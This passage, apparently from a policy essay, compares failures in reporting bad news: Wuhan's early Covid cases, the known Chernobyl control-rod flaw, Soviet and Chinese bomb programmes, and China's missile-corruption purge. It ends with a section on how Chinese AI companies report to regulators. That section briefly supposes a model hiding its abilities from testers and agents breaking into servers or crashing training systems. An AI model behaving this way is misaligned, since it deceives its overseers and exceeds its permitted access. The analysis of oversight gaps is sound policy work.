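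The documents leave little doubt that from 14 January the problem was disclosure rather than upward reporting. Officials at the top of the health system had concluded that a pandemic was likely but did not make this public. Before that date both problems existed and made each other worse. Doctors who had not heard that some patients had no link to the market were less likely to recognise such cases, and the national broadcast about the eight people accused of spreading rumours gave doctors across China a reason not to report.

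### The mayor's permission

On 27 January the mayor of Wuhan, Zhou Xianwang, admitted in an interview with China Central Television that the city had not disclosed information in good time. He explained that as a local official he could release it only after receiving authorisation.

He had a point, because the law on infectious diseases at the time gave the power to announce epidemics to the national health authority and to provinces that it authorised. Local governments therefore still needed permission after SARS. Wuhan issued its first public notice on 31 December with national approval, and National Health Commission officials have said they ordered it.

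But the rule concerned announcements to the public. It did not stop the city's hospitals from filing cases in the network, which the law required, or oblige a district official to tell them to wait. The city could presumably have cancelled its banquet without announcing anything about a virus. Zhou's defence therefore covers the failure to warn the public but not the failure to tell Beijing. He was still mayor in May 2020, three months after the city's party secretary lost his post.

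### New laws, five years later

The Independent Panel credited Wuhan's clinicians and laboratory staff with investigating quickly but concluded that information about cases was still not available soon enough. Its interim report found that local and national health authorities in China could have applied public health measures more forcefully, according to The Week's *Independent panel slams China and WHO over Covid-19 response*.

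In February 2020, Xi said that some localities had responded with confusion and reversed their policies within a day. He called on officials to shore up weak links and close institutional loopholes. Yang argues that this shifted attention from the political incentives to keep quiet to technical repairs. The legislature planned to draft or revise 17 laws in 2020 and 2021. It banned eating wild land animals on 24 February 2020 and passed other measures on animals and biosafety fairly quickly. But it did not finish the two laws that mattered most for reporting until 2025, more than two years after China had given up its zero-Covid policy. In the meantime, the government set up a National Disease Prevention and Control Administration.

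The revised Infectious Diseases Prevention and Control Law took effect on 1 September 2025 and the new Public Health Emergency Response Law two months later. Under the revised law, hospitals must report an outbreak of unknown cause through the network within two hours. People who report an outbreak promptly can receive a reward, and they face no legal liability if investigators then rule out an epidemic. During an outbreak, disease control authorities at county level and above must publish case numbers for their own areas.

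In the reporting model, the reward raises R, the gain from candour, and the protection for false alarms lowers M. A city in Wuhan's position could no longer claim that it lacked the power to publish. But the protection covers only reports made through official channels, so it would not have covered Li's message to his classmates. Much of M was never a legal penalty. A hospital director who reports a case of unexplained pneumonia against the wishes of the city's health commission will still depend on that commission afterwards, and Yang expects such political and administrative pressures to keep limiting what the reforms achieve.

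## The reactor flaw known before Chernobyl

Soviet nuclear engineers warned in writing that the emergency shutdown of their RBMK reactors could briefly speed up the nuclear reaction. They sent the warning to other institutes and to plant directors more than two years before an RBMK exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986. In Wuhan, by contrast, hospitals held back cases that the law required them to report.

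The fullest technical account is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7 after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) advisory group that wrote it. In 1986 the group had largely accepted the Soviet claim that the operators were to blame. It shifted the emphasis toward the reactor's faults after two Soviet reports of 1991, which INSAG-7 reprints. One came from a commission that N. A. Shteynberg chaired for the Soviet nuclear regulator. The directors of the institutes that had developed the reactor helped write the other, and they listed the same faults even though they had reason to play them down.

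### Steam and control rods

In a reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, which release more neutrons. In an RBMK, graphite blocks slow the neutrons so that they split atoms more readily, and water flows through about 1,660 fuel tubes to carry away the heat. The water also absorbs neutrons. When it boils, steam takes its place and absorbs far fewer, so the reaction speeds up, produces more heat and boils more water. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient, where a void is a steam bubble.

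The effect grew as the fuel aged. Physicists measure reactivity, a chain reaction's tendency to speed up or slow down, in units of β, the share of neutrons that emerge after a short delay. Below 1β, power climbs slowly enough for control systems to respond, but above that it can multiply within a second. The designers calculated that boiling would add no more than about 2β, and that the reactor would shut itself down if all the water turned to steam. Measurements at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, gave −0.22β with fresh fuel but +5.1β once much of the fuel had burned. Shteynberg's commission attributed the high value to the designers' wish to save money by burning the fuel for longer.

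The other fault was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and move down into the core to stop the reaction. On most rods, a 4.5-metre length of graphite hung below the absorbing part and kept water out of the channel while the rod was up. The core was 7 metres tall, so a fully raised rod left 1.25 metres of water at each end of the graphite. When the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction at the bottom of the core could speed up for the first few seconds. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second and took 18 seconds to go all the way in.

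This did little harm if enough rods were already partly inserted, because their absorbing ends began to slow the reaction at once. Operators tracked this with the operating reactivity margin, roughly the equivalent number of control rods still in the core. The table shows the effects at different margins, as calculated after the accident.

| Margin (equivalent rods) | First effect of an emergency shutdown |
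|---|---|
| About 30 | The reaction slows strongly |
| About 15, the minimum under the operating rules | The reaction slows only weakly in the first six seconds |
| 7 | The reaction speeds up for the first eight seconds |

About a minute before the operators of Chernobyl's Unit 4 pressed the emergency button, their margin was 8.

### The Leningrad accident of 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed in Leningrad Unit 1 and the reactor released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The ministry that was responsible for the reactor's design and built the Soviet Union's nuclear weapons appointed a commission to refine the safety requirements. In May 1976 its members wrote that the emergency system had to stop the reaction fast enough to outweigh the extra reactivity from steam. The Kurchatov Institute, the physics institute that acted as the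 reactor's scientific manager, wanted an additional, faster system. The members asked the Kurchatov Institute and the design institute, NIKIET, to study the question together.

Shteynberg's commission inferred from these recommendations that the members who made them already knew the reactor's design was at fault. They would hardly have asked for a faster shutdown system if they had thought one badly made tube was the cause.

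The RBMKs then switched to more enriched fuel, and engineers installed automatic controls for different parts of the core. But tests showed that even with the new fuel, the steam effect approached +5β as the fuel burned. Nobody built the faster shutdown system before 1986. Those in charge of operating the other RBMKs did not learn the real causes of the accident, and the staff at Chernobyl knew neither its nature nor its causes.

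After Leningrad, a new rule required operators to shut down the reactor if the margin fell below 15 rods, according to an account by Anatoly Dyatlov in Nuclear Engineering International. Dyatlov was the deputy chief engineer who supervised the fatal test, and he later went to prison for his part in the accident. He wrote that operators understood the limit as a way to keep power evenly spread through the core, and that the documentation did not mention that the emergency system could drive the power up at a low margin. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but Shteynberg's commission reached the same conclusion.

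An operator who did not know the reason for the rule could not judge how dangerous it might be to break it. The control room also had no direct display of the margin, which a computer about 50 metres away took 10 to 15 minutes to calculate. On the day before the explosion, Unit 4 ran below the limit for over six hours, and Shteynberg's commission assumed that the staff did this deliberately.

### The rod tests of 1983

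In November and December 1983, engineers calibrated the control rods of two new reactors, Ignalina Unit 1 in Lithuania and Chernobyl Unit 4, the reactor that later exploded. In both, they found that reactivity rose when certain rods began to move down from the top. Unit 4 had not yet begun to produce electricity.

The Kurchatov Institute wrote about the result on 23 December, describing how danger could arise in ordinary operation. If power fell by half, for instance because one turbine had stopped, the margin would shrink and the power distribution would become distorted. An emergency shutdown might then add reactivity. The institute added: "It seems likely that a more thorough analysis will reveal other dangerous situations." It proposed redesigning the rods, analysing possible accidents using the rods' measured behaviour, and limiting the number of fully raised rods in the meantime.

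NIKIET's letter followed on 2 February 1984. Forgotten Chernobyl, an enthusiasts' website, has published a translation. Its date and main advice match those of the letter that Shteynberg's commission cites, but its reference number differs. Y. M. Cherkashov, a deputy head of NIKIET, signed the letter. The mailing list included the Kurchatov Institute and the directors of the Kursk, Smolensk, Ignalina and Chernobyl plants. It identified several organisations only by post-box number, a common Soviet way of hiding who they were.

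Cherkashov described the mechanism correctly, including the water columns beneath the graphite. But a plant director could easily have read his letter as reassurance. The largest effect in the tests was 0.03β, about 3% of the level at which power runs away. Cherkashov wrote that the effect had never appeared when all the rods went down together, because some were always partly inserted. He called it "a known phenomenon" and said decisions on it had already been made.

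He also listed remedies, the simplest of which was to let no more than 150 rods rise all the way and keep the rest at least half a metre inside the core. Longer-term options included a shorter core and a longer joint between the graphite and the absorber, which would remove the lower water column. Shteynberg's commission pointed out that the limit of 150 rods would still have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5, far below the 15 that the operating rules required.

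The table sets the main recommendations beside what followed.

| Date | Recommendation | Before April 1986 | After the accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1976 | Faster emergency shutdown | Not built | Additional rods that go in within 2.5 seconds |
| February 1977 | Push short rods up from below in an emergency | Not done at most units, including Chernobyl Unit 4 | Included in the official safety programme |
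| December 1983 | Remove the water column under the graphite | Not done | New rods without it |
| December 1983 and February 1984 | Limit the number of fully raised rods | Never added to the operating rules | All except the short rods kept 1.2 metres inside the core |

The designers announced the main safety measures less than six weeks after the explosion, so they very likely knew about the problem beforehand.

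### The KGB's reports to the Party

The KGB, the security police, gave the leadership separate information about the plant. Bird In Flight (2016) published extracts from its files. Eight years before the accident, KGB sources among the construction workers reported work so poor that it could cause radioactive contamination. On 14 August 1984 a KGB colonel reported that specialists considered the reactors unreliable. Turko (1984), in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, mentioned missing protective layers and other structural flaws that could cause accidents.

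In Euromaidan Press' *Chernobyl nuclear plant was doomed, declassified KGB documents reveal* (2018), the archivist Andrii Kohut says the KGB wrote the reports mainly for the Communist Party's Central Committee, which did not run the plant. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups* (2021), citing Ukraine's security service, reports that information about the plant reached the Moscow leadership in 1983. According to the unsealed documents, the authorities covered up a 1982 radiation release at the plant.

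Turko and Kohut describe faults in the structure and the concrete, and neither mentions the control rods. A KGB informant could see cracks between concrete blocks, but to find the rod effect he would have had to measure reactivity or talk to someone who had. LB.ua's *Purely Soviet (self-)destruction* (2026) criticises the KGB for reporting to the Party rather than to the ministry or to specialists. Reporting to the Party protected the reports from the people they could embarrass, but Party officials then needed experts to tell them which complaints mattered, and the leading experts on the RBMK worked for the institutes that had developed it.

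### The test and the first reports

On 25 April 1986 the staff of Unit 4 were preparing to test whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it spun down. The regional grid controller asked them to wait, so they held the reactor at half power for about nine more hours. Later that night its power fell almost to zero. Xenon, a by-product that absorbs neutrons, built up in the core, and the operators raised more control rods to compensate. They got the power back to 200 megawatts and went ahead with the test, although the plan called for at least 700.

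At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency button. Alarms for a rapid rise in power sounded three seconds later, about as long as a rod takes to travel 1.25 metres. Calculations suggest power rose by a factor of several tens within about five seconds, and the reactor broke apart. The IAEA's advisers say the exact trigger may never be known. They still think the operators acted badly in changing the test on the spot, but no longer see this as the main explanation.

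The first reports of the damage were misleading partly because most of the radiation meters at hand that night could show no more than 3.6 roentgens an hour, roughly 0.035 sieverts. The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, passed a figure of that order to his superiors. UNITED24 Media's *Chornobyl's secret files show the disaster was even worse than we thought* puts the level in some areas near the reactor at hundreds of sieverts an hour and gives seven sieverts as a lethal dose. A person would receive that dose in about 200 hours at the reported level, but in about two minutes at 200 sieverts an hour. A reading at the top of a meter's scale is only a minimum, but a superior who receives just the number can't tell that the true level may be far higher.

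Plant officials also tried to present the situation as fully under control after the meltdown had begun, according to KGB documents described in Euromaidan Press' *Kremlin knew Chernobyl was an accident waiting to happen* (2021).

Moscow soon stopped relying on the plant for information. A government commission arrived on the evening of 26 April, and the authorities evacuated the neighbouring city of Pripyat the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. On 27 and 28 April specialists obtained the reactor's own recordings, which showed that hardly any control rods had been in the core and that the power had risen out of control. Within about two days, Moscow's experts knew that the accident was very serious and roughly what kind it was. The government did not inform the country or foreign governments until the evening of 28 April, after a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the fallout.

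### The argument over the cause

Vladimir Volkov headed the Kurchatov Institute's research group on RBMK safety. On 1 May, days after the explosion, he wrote to the institute's director, Anatoly Alexandrov, that the core's design and a poor understanding of its physics had caused the accident, not the operators' actions. Eight days later he sent the same explanation to the country's leaders. In a 1987 paper he called an accident of this kind inevitable.

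In the official inquiry, however, a commission under a deputy minister from the ministry that had overseen the reactor's design blamed an interruption in the flow of cooling water on 5 May. At the end of May, specialists from the Ministry of Power, which ran the plant, replied that the rods and the steam effect were fundamental causes. Alexandrov, who led the institute that had been the reactor's scientific manager, chaired two meetings in June to consider the evidence. According to Shteynberg's commission, these meetings attributed the accident solely to staff errors. In August, Soviet experts told an international meeting in Vienna that the accident had required an extremely improbable combination of violations.

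The Politburo knew by July 1986 that the reactor's design was at fault, as well as the staff, according to a notice from the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington, that mashupmaster reposted in *Hidden Cold War History*. Soviet experts first publicly acknowledged the rod effect in 1987, after Western analysts had suggested it to explain why the power had risen so fast. Operators elsewhere could have learned about it from the 1983 tests, but the designers didn't admit it until the explosion, a rival ministry and foreign calculations forced them to.

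### Why the warnings changed so little

Secrecy explains the failure after Leningrad better than the failure after Ignalina. In 1975 the ministry gave out a false or at least incomplete cause for the Leningrad accident, so other plants could not learn from it. But in 1984 NIKIET sent its letter to the plants' directors, so someone at Chernobyl could have told the operators. The IAEA's advisers note that nobody followed up the information. Secrecy may still have limited who could read the letter or ask questions about it.

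A stronger explanation is that NIKIET, which had designed the rods, also assessed the danger they posed and decided whether to change them. Soviet rules required designers to list every departure from the safety standards and get the regulator's approval for each. The design documents for Unit 4 contained no such list, so there were no recorded departures to correct. Until 1984 the committee that supervised nuclear safety was part of the ministry responsible for the design.

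Production pressure also mattered. The designers had rejected the usual fast shutdown because the plants supplied a large share of the grid's power, and chose a system that lowered power in a controlled way. Replacing the rods would probably have required long outages at every RBMK. But a limit on raised rods would have cost much less, and nobody imposed that either, so production pressure can't be the whole explanation.

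The engineers also underestimated the danger. According to the IAEA's advisers, there was a widespread view that the conditions in which the rod effect mattered would never occur. Soviet computers were poor, and three-dimensional models of the core became available only shortly before the accident. A measured effect of 0.03β did not look catastrophic. The Kurchatov Institute had asked for the analysis that might have shown the danger, but nobody carried it out in time.

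The evidence for fear is the weakest. Cherkashov signed a letter that described a serious flaw in his own institute's reactor, and he still worked there in 1991, when he helped approve one of the Soviet reports. The penalty for bringing bad news (M in the reporting model) seems to have been low for an engineer who described the flaw as a known technical matter and proposed modest remedies. It might have been much higher for one who demanded that the country shut down its RBMKs. Fear could therefore have affected how strongly people worded their warnings without stopping them from writing.

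A warning that nobody sends and a warning that nobody acts on both leave the reactor as it was, but they need different remedies. The chance that a warning leads to a repair is

chance that it arrives × chance that the recipient acts.

Suppose a warning must pass through the five-level chain used earlier, which delivers it 33% of the time, and the recipient acts on one in ten of the warnings received. The chance of a repair is then about 3%.

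| Change | Chance of a repair |
|---|---|
| None | 3% |
| Add a separate second chain | 5% |
| Every warning arrives | 10% |
| Recipients act on half of the warnings that arrive | 16% |

Rewards for candour and independent channels improve only the first number. To raise the second, the Soviet Union would have needed someone outside the design institute who understood the reactor, had to answer the letters and could order the plants to limit the rods. The Central Committee had the authority, but the reports it received from the KGB were about concrete. The physicists who understood the rods could not impose their recommendations.

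The surviving papers may exaggerate how willing Soviet engineers were to speak up. They include Cherkashov's letter, but an engineer who noticed the same effect in 1980 and kept quiet would have left no trace.

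## Bomb and missile programmes watched by the top leadership

The Soviet leadership paid little attention to the RBMK's control rods until a reactor exploded. One could argue that rulers do hear the truth about the few projects they care about most, because they watch those projects closely and nobody dares to deceive them. The early nuclear weapons programmes are the best evidence for this. Stalin and Mao both terrified the people around them, and both got a working bomb. But Xi Jinping presumably cares as much about China's Rocket Force, which controls the country's nuclear missiles, and anonymous sources say that corruption there left some missiles unable to fly.

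### Stalin, Beria and the physicists

On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin signed a decree that put the Soviet bomb project under a Special Committee of nine people. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, chaired it. Two members were physicists: Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, and Pyotr Kapitsa. The economist Vladimir Shamberg (2001) explains in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* that the committee could give orders to any ministry and reported regularly to Stalin. The First Chief Directorate ran the laboratories and plants under the committee. The decree barred every other institution from asking what the directorate was doing.

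The historian David Holloway puts the Soviet atomic project's workforce at over 600,000 in 1951 (*David Holloway's Interview*, Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018), but very few people stood between its leading scientists and Stalin. Yulii Khariton, who ran the weapons laboratory, could telephone Beria directly, according to his *Obituary* in The Independent. Kurchatov and the head of the First Chief Directorate lived beside the first plutonium-producing reactor for more than a year while workers installed it and started it up. In the chain model used earlier, a chain this short is about twice as likely to deliver a report as one with five levels.

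Stalin also met Kurchatov in person, and in January 1946 he told him to build on a Russian scale and spare no expense. The Carnegie Corporation (1995) quotes Stalin as saying, "Ask for whatever you like. You won't be refused."

Beria also had a source of information inside each plant, a secret police officer known as "Beria's representative" who acted as a kind of deputy director. At a banquet in the late 1940s, one of these officers told Khariton that he received many letters about him and believed none. Khariton was an easy target for denunciation because he was Jewish, had taken his doctorate at Cambridge and had a mother in Jerusalem.

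### Checking the physicists against stolen secrets

According to PBS, Beria knew no physics and distrusted both his spies and his scientists. His distrust had already delayed Soviet work on the bomb. In July 1941 a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and a Soviet agent got its report to Moscow that October. Nobody acted on it. The German army was approaching Moscow, and Beria suspected a trap. The Independent quotes him warning an intelligence adviser: "If this is disinformation, I'll put you all in the cellar." Kurchatov first saw the report about a year after it arrived, and judged that very good physicists had written it.

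From then on, scientists could check the intelligence, and Beria could use it to check their work. In July 1943 Kurchatov reviewed 237 reports from the United States, worried that some might be fabrications meant to mislead Soviet science. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, later supplied the design of the plutonium bomb. Soviet specialists accepted it as genuine only after many experiments and calculations, then copied it for their first bomb.

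Most of the project's scientists knew nothing about the spying. Kurchatov couldn't say where his information came from, so many of them believed that another Soviet group was working on the same problems. This probably discouraged bluffing, since a physicist who made up a result could not tell whether his superiors already had the right answer.

Beria also made his own checks, some of them crude. When Kurchatov started the first experimental reactor in December 1946, Beria asked, "Is that it?" At the plutonium plant he asked Anatoly Alexandrov, who later led the Kurchatov Institute at the time of Chernobyl, how he could be sure that a piece of metal was plutonium. When Alexandrov invited him to feel that it was warm, Beria replied that somebody could have heated it. His check on the August 1949 bomb test was better. The physicist Mikhail Meshcheryakov had watched the American tests of 1946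 as an official observer, and after the explosion Beria drove over to ask him whether it looked the same.

A 1945 decree put Beria in charge of both the atomic project and foreign intelligence on atomic weapons, so Stalin's two sources of information were not independent. Beria could have held back a laboratory's failure and the stolen data that would have exposed it. But he could not control what Kurchatov said in Stalin's office or whether the bomb exploded.

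### Bad news in the Soviet project

Some bad news did reach Stalin. A decree of June 1946 called for experimental bombs by September 1947. Holloway told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Beria had to write to Stalin to say the project could not meet its first deadlines. The plutonium bomb was about two years late. Beria stayed in charge until after Stalin's death.

The clearest case of a scientist reporting a failure to Beria comes from a uranium enrichment plant in the Urals. The plant pumped uranium gas through thousands of fine filters. The lighter atoms needed for a bomb pass through these slightly more easily. The first sections started up in 1948, but the machinery kept breaking down, and so much gas decomposed that almost no highly enriched uranium reached the final stages. Isaak Kikoin, the physicist in charge, consulted German specialists working in the Soviet Union, but they could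 not help.

When Beria came to the plant, Kikoin and several colleagues told him what they had done and what was going wrong. According to Shamberg, Beria answered that the country had given them everything they asked for and that they had three months to finish. If they failed, he said, they should "prepare rusks", meaning dried bread to take to prison. Nobody took minutes, so the wording comes from later recollection.

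Before he left, Beria arranged for leading chemists to advise the plant. The engineers replaced some of the machines, fitted new motors and built a workshop to supply dry air, but the plant could still enrich uranium only to 75%, and the bomb needed 94%. A second plant with a 6,000-tonne electromagnet raised the enrichment to that level, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb made with this uranium in 1951. Kikoin did not go to prison, and he became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1953 and twice received the country's highest civilian honour.

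In November 1945 Kapitsa wrote to Stalin that Beria was like a conductor who waved the baton but could not read the score. He proposed attaching scientists to senior officials to make sure their decisions were scientifically correct, and asked to leave the committee. According to Holloway, he also asked Stalin to show Beria the letter, so that nobody would take it for a denunciation. Stalin let him leave the committee in December. In August 1946 Kapitsa also lost the directorship of his institute, but he was not arrested.

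Kikoin told Beria that the machines didn't work, while Kapitsa told Stalin that Beria was the wrong man to run the project. Both messages got through, but only Kapitsa lost his job over his. Even in Stalin's most favoured project, it was safer to report a technical problem than a problem with the person in charge.

Shamberg repeats a story from veterans of the project that Beria kept a list of the punishments each participant would receive if the test failed, starting with execution for the leading scientists. Holloway doubts the story because nobody has found such a list, but thinks it shows how the scientists saw their own position.

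### Zhou Enlai's commission

China built its bomb under Mao, whom provincial officials had misled about grain. In 1961, after the Great Leap Forward had failed, officials debated whether to continue the nuclear programme, and Mao decided that it must go on, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964.

Premier Zhou Enlai supervised the preparations for China's first nuclear test through the Central Special Commission. According to ThePrint's *The story of how China tested its first nuclear bomb*, an extract from a book by the political scientist Taylor Fravel, the commission set up a test command in April 1964 under General Zhang Aiping, who reported directly to Zhou. After a trial of the bomb's components in August, Zhang was to give Zhou the results over a special telephone line between the test site and Zhou's office.

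In September the commission disagreed about whether to test in October or in the spring of 1965. Zhou took both options to Mao and Liu Shaoqi, so Mao knew his experts were divided when he chose the earlier date.

Then a new weather forecast threatened the test. Zhang sent his assistant to Beijing to tell Zhou and propose waiting for better weather between 15 and 20 October. Zhou agreed and sent the report to Mao and seven other leaders, who approved the delay. Zhang suffered no visible harm for reporting the problem. Soon after the test, Zhou gave him the schedule for the next three steps, which ended with a hydrogen bomb in 1967, and in 1982 Zhang became defence minister.

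This shows that the route worked, but it is a weak test of candour. Nobody was to blame for the weather, so M, the penalty for bringing bad news, was close to zero. A designer reporting the failure of his or her own component would have risked a larger penalty.

In early 1966, China considered a riskier test, launching a missile with a live nuclear warhead. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles* reports that the technical institutions involved presented evidence on whether the test could succeed, and that Zhou chaired the meeting that approved it on 11 March. It gives this account to rebut a claim that radicals of the Cultural Revolution had pushed the test through. The order of events suggests that the engineers gave their views before Zhou decided.

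Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who oversaw military research, also protected the scientists. In 1961 he backed rules that reserved most of their working week for research, which limited the time they could spend in political meetings. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* argues that the party and the army shielded the programme from Mao's interventions. Scientists can admit failures more safely to a protector, but he can then decide what the ruler hears. Mao may have known less about the setbacks than Zhou and Nie did.

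### Reports of water in the missiles

In the summer of 2023 China suddenly replaced the commanders of its Rocket Force. By the end of the year the legislature had expelled nine senior officers, including former Rocket Force commanders and officials who bought military equipment. The government did not explain why.

On 6 January 2024, Bloomberg offered an explanation for China's military purge. It reported that some missiles held water instead of fuel and some silo lids didn't work properly, according to the Arms Control Association's *Chinese Military Purge Said to Show Corruption, Weakness*. The War Zone's *Water-Filled Missiles, Silo Problems Behind China Purge* attributes the claims to unnamed people familiar with American intelligence. Bloomberg did not say which type of missile it meant, which matters because manufacturers cast solid fuel inside a missile, so it could not simply be replaced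 with water.

Three days later the Federation of American Scientists (2024) wrote to the US defence secretary that no Pentagon report or speech had mentioned these problems. The group's *What Did the DOD Know About Chinese Missiles* treats the claims as unproven.

Investigators in Beijing have published no findings about the missiles, so it is unclear how long any faults went unnoticed. If the faulty lids were in China's newest silo fields, they can't have been there for very long. Those fields were still under construction when researchers discovered them in satellite images in 2021, about two years before the command changed. Water in older missiles could have been there for much longer.

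Technicians and suppliers would probably have been the first to know of a fault. To report it, they would have had to go through commanders and procurement officials, some of whom may have been taking bribes on the same contracts. The table separates what the Chinese authorities have announced from what others have claimed.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Missiles held water and silo lids failed | Unnamed people familiar with US intelligence |
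| Corruption made Xi less likely to start a major military action | An unnamed source, describing what US officials believed |
| Officers responsible for missiles and procurement lost their posts | Official announcements, without reasons |
| China's top general, Zhang Youxia, was under investigation in 2026 | Defence ministry statement |
| The missile faults led to Zhang's fall | Press reports, with no clear source |

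### The purges up to 2026

The purge later moved beyond the Rocket Force. Li Shangfu, who had run the military's equipment department, lost his post as defence minister in October 2023. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The Irish Times' *Top Chinese general investigated for corruption amid escalation of military purge* (2026) notes that this left only Xi and the military's discipline chief on the Central Military Commission, which usually has seven members. NDTV's *Behind China's Military Purge* cites a New York Times count in which only seven of at least 30 generals and admirals in top roles at the start of 2023 still appeared to be active.

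Zee News' *चीन* (2026) reports that in June the legislature removed the head of the equipment department and five other officers from its membership, again without giving a reason. Fakti's *Purge in Beijing! China removes two of its top generals* reports that by late August the legislature had removed Zhang and Liu from the state's military commission, but that no announcement mentioned their seats on the party's parallel body.

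Xi may have learned in 2023 that his missiles were unreliable and dismissed the people responsible. The unnamed source's claim about his military plans makes sense only if he knew of the corruption. But dismissals can have other causes. The army's newspaper accused Zhang and Liu of undermining Xi's authority over the military as well as of corruption, and Zee News quotes a former CIA analyst, Dennis Wilder, who thought Zhang had simply become too powerful.

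In August 2026, three years after the first dismissals, the military asked the public to report procurement violations in the Rocket Force, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks public tips on procurement violations in elite Rocket Force* (2026). The Taiwanese broadcaster SETN's *中共火箭軍再成反腐箭靶 共軍公開徵集採購涉貪線索* adds that the call runs until 30 November and covers suppliers, the experts who review bids, and insiders. The military wants solid evidence on everything from construction to medical supplies. The notice suggests that the leadership doesn't trust the usual reports to show everything that went wrong. The appeal bypasses the commanders, but the tips still go to the military.

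The purges may also make further reports of faults less likely. Someone who has known about a fault since 2022 would have to explain four years of silence, and the punishment for that is now harsher. Xi has also lost people who could have judged a technical or operational warning, including Zhang and Liu, the last generals on the commission with combat experience.

### Why a bomb was harder to lie about

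A scientist on the bomb projects who hid a fatal flaw could expect a test to expose it within a few years, in front of the leadership. A flaw in a missile may go unnoticed for decades, because the missile can sit in its silo that long without anyone trying to launch it.

Suppose a force has 300 missiles, 10% of them are faulty, and it launches ten chosen at random over five years. There is about a 66% chance that at least one launch fails, so the leadership will probably learn that something is wrong. But an officer hiding one faulty missile faces only a 3% chance that it will be among the ten. With the penalties used earlier, he would report it only if that chance were above 30%.

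If one failed launch led to an inspection of every missile, his chance of discovery would rise to about 66% and he would do better to report. Both figures hold only if the missiles tested are chosen at random. If commanders choose them and prepare them for launch, the tests reveal much less.

Beria could check his scientists' results against American research. Xi may have had no comparable way to check his missiles, and if American intelligence did find the faults first, he had no reason to expect it to warn him.

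The penalties are harder to compare, because Beria threatened people for failing as well as for lying. Fear of punishment for failure can encourage candour if a report brings help. Let F be the penalty for failing, s the chance of success after reporting a problem, and s′ the chance of success after hiding it. If everyone will eventually see the failure, reporting is better when

(s − s′) × F > M.

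If Kikoin had a 70% chance of success with help and a 20% chance without it, and F was 10, the left side would be 5, so he would report even if M was 3. By reporting the breakdowns, he got chemists, motors and dry air, but also a threat of prison. The local officials who reported grain shortages in 1959 got no such help, so for them s was hardly higher than s′.

Kikoin also had nothing criminal to confess, because his difficulties came from an unfamiliar technology. If a supplier and an officer have pocketed the money for a missile's fuel, reporting the missing fuel means confessing to theft. An amnesty could make confessing less dangerous, but would be hard to offer during an anti-corruption campaign.

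Even in the Soviet project, these incentives covered only what the test measured. Stalin could learn from an explosion that the bomb worked, but not whether the prisoners who did the most dangerous jobs were safe. After Beria's arrest in 1953, the First Chief Directorate became the ministry that later oversaw the RBMK's design. It still employed excellent physicists, but there was no scheduled test, like that of a bomb, at which the leadership would see a flaw in a power reactor's control rods.

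## Chinese AI developers and their regulators

China's leading AI models come from companies with customers and investors. The best known are DeepSeek, Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot (Kimi), Z.ai (GLM), Xiaomi and MiniMax. When an engineer at one of these companies sees a model deceive its testers, the Party leadership will usually hear about it only if the company tells a regulator or someone outside the company notices the same thing.

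### The route from an engineer to the leadership

The most important regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). It also serves as the office of a Party commission on cyberspace that Xi Jinping chairs, so a warning that reaches the head of the CAC is one step from Xi. The industry ministry and the state economic planner share responsibility for AI, but their job also includes making the industry grow.

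The reasons for silence in the table are inferences from what each group stands to lose.

| Link | What it can see | Reason to keep quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who train and test the model | Test results and records of what the model did | Delay to their own project, trouble with managers |
| Company management | What engineers report | A postponed release, lost sales, attention from regulators |
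| Provincial cyberspace office | What the company files | The company may be one of the province's proudest successes |
| CAC | Provincial reports and its own checks | Its own rules failed to prevent the problem |
| Party leadership | Reports from the CAC and ministries, and what founders and scientists say in person | |

Management is probably the least likely to pass on a problem, because reporting it would hurt the company. Suppose, for illustration, that engineers, the province and the CAC each pass on a problem 80% of the time, but management does so 30% of the time. The chance that the leadership hears of the problem is then 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 15%. Making both government offices perfectly reliable would raise it to 24%, while making management as reliable as the others would raise it to 41%.

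Some founders could bypass regulators and report directly to top leaders. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of releasing a model that shook financial markets in January 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). But a founder has more to lose from an alarming report than anyone else in the company, so this route would not give leaders an independent account of safety failures.

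### What companies must report

The main binding rule is the CAC's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures of 2025. Alex Colville, who follows Chinese AI for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, notes that companies must report serious incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public.

An ordinary company reports to the cyberspace office of its province, which passes the most serious cases to the CAC. Operators of critical infrastructure report to the department that supervises their sector and to the police. Under the measures, these operators have one hour to report and most other companies have four. An overview written by ChatGPT, included in a post on a translation blog (Cowhig 2026), gives the same range. It also mentions penalties for concealment and a reporting line, 12387, that individuals can use, but an AI-written summary is weak authority.

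The measures grade an incident by how much damage it does, such as how many people's data leaked or how much money was lost. This works for an attack on a bank, but a model can behave alarmingly without damaging anything. On a plain reading, the duty would apply to three kinds of event as follows.

| Event | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another firm's servers and steals data | Yes, if the damage is serious enough |
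| An agent crashes the developer's own training system | Only if the damage meets the same standard |
| A model hides its abilities from testers | Probably not, since nothing has been damaged |

The last event may be the most important warning about loss of control, but the rule doesn't require the company to report it. China's 2023 rules on generative AI don't require it either, because they cover services offered to the public and exempt models still in development.

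### The May 2026 policy on agents

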